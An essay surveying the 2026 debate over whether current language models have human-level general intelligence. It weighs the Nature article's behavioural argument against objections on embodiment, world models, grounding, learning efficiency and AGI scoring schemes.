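*Nature* published the best-known case for a positive answer in February 2026, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The four researchers, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue roughly as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. People recognise it in each other from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
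3. What they recognise is a sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. A person has enough, and a pocket calculator doesn't.
4. Current language models give more evidence of breadth and depth than people usually ask of each other.
5. So, by the standard that people apply to each other, these models have general intelligence.

*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes their definitions of breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains, "not merely superficial engagement".

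According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, the researchers sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the leading models have reached the first two levels and point out that few people ever reach the third. They also say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of working.

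Critics call language models stochastic parrots, meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Success on new problems is evidence against this claim. Olympiad problems are new each year, and the private ARC-AGI-3 games were meant to be new to every model that played them. Critics can still say that these problems were new arrangements of familiar parts, but so are most problems that people solve.

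Another objection is that language models have no world model. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the researchers' reply that a world model "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". This definition doesn't specify how many kinds of difference a system must handle. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planets' orbits predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, but did badly when they tested it on forces. By this definition, it had a world model only for some questions.

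The researchers respond to the objection that models have no body by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But Hawking learned to walk, talk and handle objects long before he lost those abilities, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without it. Daniel Story, commenting on the post, notes that the article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the researchers can't dismiss them as human bias.

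On inefficient learning, they reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed one. This is true of chess, but if both masters then take up Go, the slow learner will probably be the worse player for years. Learning speed may not matter for judging the concepts a system already has, but it matters a great deal for general understanding, which includes unfamiliar domains.

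*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article slips from general intelligence to AGI. Many people expect more from AGI, such as the ability to replace most office workers. Someone who accepts the five steps could consistently deny that AGI in this sense has arrived.

### What behaviour can show

The second step is the most controversial. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in another comment on Daily Nous that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour. A large enough look-up table could do any task a person does through a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent.

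The table would have to be absurdly large. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the number of possible 100-word messages is

1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says that size is beside the point, because the example is about what intelligence is. He is right about that, but size does matter for working out what an actual model is doing. A few trillion parameters can't hold such a table, so a model that converses well must produce its replies in some more compact way. Using concepts is one such way.

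Maudlin also argues, more usefully, that the step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which has to take account of everything we know. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is a reason to look more closely. Researchers can now examine the inside of such a system, much as you could cut the fruit open, and the results are mixed. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude changed the number of legs it gave, but many similar swaps had no such effect.

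*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a published reply to the article, makes a related objection. Vannacci says the article treats both people and language models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one, because engineers know that language models work by statistically optimising token prediction. He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without understanding, and that a claim of general intelligence would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

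However, knowing that training rewards token prediction doesn't explain how a trained network reaches a particular answer, just as knowing that evolution rewarded survival and reproduction doesn't explain how people do long division. People might also fail Vannacci's test. If neuroscientists eventually explained all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent. But he is right that calling a machine intelligent needs support in a way that calling people intelligent doesn't, because the concept of intelligence comes from the human case.

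Salvaggio thinks it is circular to build a system to pass a test and then use the same test to judge it. This is a good reason to give little weight to the Turing test, since developers train chatbots on human writing and human ratings. The objection is weaker against a correct proof or a working program, because sounding human is not enough to produce either. Salvaggio accepts something like this for code, saying that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

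Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add some evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar answers can come from different processes. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and often gave the same final classifications. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a weakness in the models, but the researchers found it by studying behaviour more closely. It therefore shows that looking at the final answer is not enough, not that behaviour is uninformative.

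### The octopus on the cable

The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. She and Alexander Koller made the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things people intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A system trained only on text gets the expressions without the intentions, so they conclude that it can't learn how the two go together.

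They illustrate this with a story. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

At first this goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it is a great invention without knowing what a coconut is, because B has said similar things before. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

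The story supports two different claims. One is a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when a task requires knowledge of the world. This prediction has not held up well. Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, although their training text covers both far more than the octopus's messages did. Othello-GPT is a closer parallel. It was trained only on lists of moves, as the octopus had only messages, yet it learned to track the state of a board it was never shown and used that to choose legal moves. Othello is much simpler than life on an island, but the network learned about something beyond the text.

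The other claim is that even an octopus that gave excellent advice would not know what "bear" means, because nothing connects its word to any bears. Good advice could not refute this. One reply is that people also learn many words only from other words. Most people who talk about Napoleon or quarks have never observed either, and rely on a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to someone who had direct contact or evidence. Bender could answer that those people have connected many other words to the world directly, and understand "Napoleon" through words like "man" and "short".

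That answer is weaker against models that also learn from images and sound. It suggests that a text-only model's understanding is limited in a particular way, much as Browning and LeCun thought, and that adding other kinds of data should help. If this is the problem, the limitation is a matter of degree.

### Bodies and children

Melanie Mitchell doubts the assumption, common in definitions of AGI, that cognitive skills can be separated from physical and social ones. Children learn about balance partly by falling over, and about promises partly by breaking them and seeing how people react. Someone who had only read about these things might use the words correctly and still miss much of what others know.

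Language models, however, are excellent at mathematics despite having no body, which suggests that cognitive skills are not completely inseparable and that some depend on physical experience much more than others. For example, the models that Beger and colleagues tested did far worse on grid puzzles when the grids were images, even though the rules were the same. The evidence on social skills is harder to interpret, because people write so much about social life that a model can learn a great deal about it without taking part.

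The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik compares large models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already discovered. Children learn from others too, but unlike libraries, they also explore by experimenting, as when a toddler drops a spoon from a high chair again and again.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence against the strongest form of this view. The model learned unfamiliar games by experimenting, without instructions, but someone had to give it the games. Children choose many of their own experiments, while the *Nature* article accepts that language models don't form independent goals as humans do. It compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. This is plausible for intelligence, but an oracle that never asked questions would have trouble finding out what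 it had misunderstood.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject an assumption often made by both sides, that a system's intelligence must be below, at or above the human level. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They call AI strange compared with familiar human intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with surprising weaknesses, sometimes within a single domain.

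One of their examples is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so that a network mislabels it, even though people can't see the change. Some critics take this as proof that the network never understood its categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and others, which found that the networks were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't detect. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, but people don't take these as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

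They conclude that one bizarre failure is not enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as excellence at one type of task is not enough to show that it has it. This seems right, but the point about failure applies only to isolated cases. GPT-4o's failed rhymes could have been isolated, but the seven models had an average error rate of about 40% when producing examples of concepts they could define, which suggests a broader problem.

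The study of altered photographs also supports the critics in one respect. If a system puts a photograph in a different category after changes that people can't see, the category is not stable in the way a concept has to be, even if it tracks something real. A system could therefore be intelligent by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition and still lack many of the concepts people have.

They also argue that no single number can measure general intelligence without arbitrary choices. Legg and Hutter proposed a well-known formula for such a number in 2007:

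Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, the sum covers all computable environments μ, V is how well the system does in each one, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so a maze that takes 3 bits to describe has 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of a market that takes 10.

However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. In this language, a system that can handle only mazes would far outscore one that can handle only markets. The order would be reversed in a language that described markets in 3 bits and mazes in 10. The formula gives a precise answer only after someone has chosen a language.

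### A score for ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They accept some arbitrariness to make AGI measurable. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. They test the abilities separately so that strengths in one area can't hide weaknesses in another.

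| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

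The total more than doubled, but three of the ten scores did not change. The tests of memory storage include remembering the name of someone the system met the previous day and summarising the ending of a draft novel it read that day. GPT-5 got no credit for any of these tests.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions the equal weights. A system that can't retain anything from one session to the next loses only 10 points, so it could still score 90%. Reynolds doubts that such a system would count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets high scores make up for low ones.

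A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be much stricter. GPT-5's total would be 0%, because it scored zero on memory storage. If it earned a tenth of the marks for that ability, its geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%. Neither total describes the model well, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that the individual abilities are more informative than any combined score.

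The pass mark may also be too high for a comparison with individual people. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, but their sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these. A defender of the *Nature* article could fairly object that a machine should not need 100% if most people wouldn't reach it.

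These scores are for older models, and some would be higher now. GPT-5 got no credit for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, for example, but Astra works out much more complicated rules in ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score for memory storage would depend on whether the testers let it keep notes.

### GPT-5 by four standards

GPT-5's results illustrate how much the answer depends on the standard:

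| Standard | In favour of general understanding | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Full marks for mathematics, reading and writing | No marks for memory storage |
| Internal mechanism | Some other language models reuse concepts across languages and tasks | Outside researchers can't examine GPT-5 in the same way |
| Manner of learning | It can pick up a task from a few examples | It needed an enormous amount of text and forgets what it learns in a session |
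| Grounding in the world | It can transcribe speech and recognise many images | No marks for visual reasoning, and no body |

If understanding is judged by behaviour, the result also depends on which behaviour counts. GPT-5 would pass if the criterion were solving problems within a single conversation, but fail if it were remembering work from the previous week, as a colleague would.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about definitions of AGI. He tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five kinds of definition. The claim holds under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or the ability to acquire new skills. Under economic definitions, the answer depends on evidence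 about whether AI can replace workers. He alone scored the evidence, which dates from 2024 and 2025, and some verdicts may already be out of date. For example, his evidence on learning new skills predates the large rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores in 2026.

Larger models might be expected to close the gap in how much data people and machines need. *the sample efficiency black hole* considers this hope. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps another factor of 20 would be enough. A standard formula for a model's loss suggests otherwise:

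L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. DeepMind's Chinchilla study estimated that α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When developers divide their computing power between parameters and data in the best way, the parameter term is β/α ≈ 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term completely. It could then reach the same loss with less data, but only by a factor of

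1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The gap between a child's millions of words and a model's trillions is many thousands of times larger than this. If the formula holds, making the same kind of model bigger will not be enough to close that gap. But the formula describes one way of training, and better methods could still save much more data, as they did for Atari games.

### When a test falls

Supporters of AI often complain that critics shift their standards, proposing a harder test once a machine passes one they had said required real understanding. Chess is the usual example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list shifting standards among their objections to the idea of human-level intelligence.

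When a machine passes such a test, either the critic was wrong about machines or the test was a poor measure of understanding. Suppose a critic gives a model a 10% chance of having a certain concept. The critic expects a model with the concept to pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it to pass 5% of the time. If the model passes, the critic should raise the 10% to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

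If a shortcut would let a model without the concept pass 60% of the time, the same calculation gives only a 15% probability that a model that passes has the concept. So a critic can reasonably remain sceptical after a pass, but needs evidence other than the pass itself that such a shortcut exists.

The best way to get this evidence is to change the test so that the shortcut no longer works. When researchers did this to a test of argument comprehension, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing, which showed that the original test was poor. When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1 with punctuation marks, GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its score, so it had not relied mainly on the digits. People could see by inspecting chess programs that they won by searching through moves, so winning at chess did not require general intelligence and was a poor test of it.

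The critic's exact claim also matters. Language models now easily answer the common-sense questions that Marcus had said were beyond deep learning, and better tests can't make that claim true. Steven Pinker handled a similar situation well in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*. He admitted that models such as GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what large networks could do, but denied the separate claim that this made them a path to omniscience.

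Readers can check whether critics have changed their standards by looking at lists the critics published in advance. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, wrote that an AGI would have to be general, adaptable and creative, have common sense, and remember earlier problems and solutions to avoid repeating its mistakes. Leading models now do well on generality and common sense, and adapt well within a single task. Their creativity is disputed, and they still depend on notes for long-term memory. Critics who point to memory today are applying a standard that was already on Sublime's list.

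François Chollet has replaced his ARC test several times as models have caught up with each version. Its purpose has stayed fairly consistent, because he has defined intelligence since 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In late 2024 he also gave an end point for this process, saying that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is demanding because a system with a single odd weakness would fail it, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect even a highly intelligent machine to have some such weaknesses. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even after Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3.

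Marcus thinks the other side has changed its standards. In 2026 he, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including new ones, and that recent claims rely on success on benchmarks instead. They say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is weak evidence about intelligence because productivity also depends on how quickly companies adopt the technology.

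Their historical point is partly right, since many early definitions did stress new environments. But Legg and Hutter's definition, one of those they rely on, measures only how well a system achieves its goals, regardless of what happens inside it. It therefore doesn't support their separate complaint that behaviour is not enough.

Marcus also co-wrote the ten-ability definition of AGI with 32 others, so he has put his name to specific tests and a pass mark. If a model scores 100% on those tests and he still denies that it is AGI, it will be fair to accuse him of shifting standards unless he can show that the model used shortcuts.
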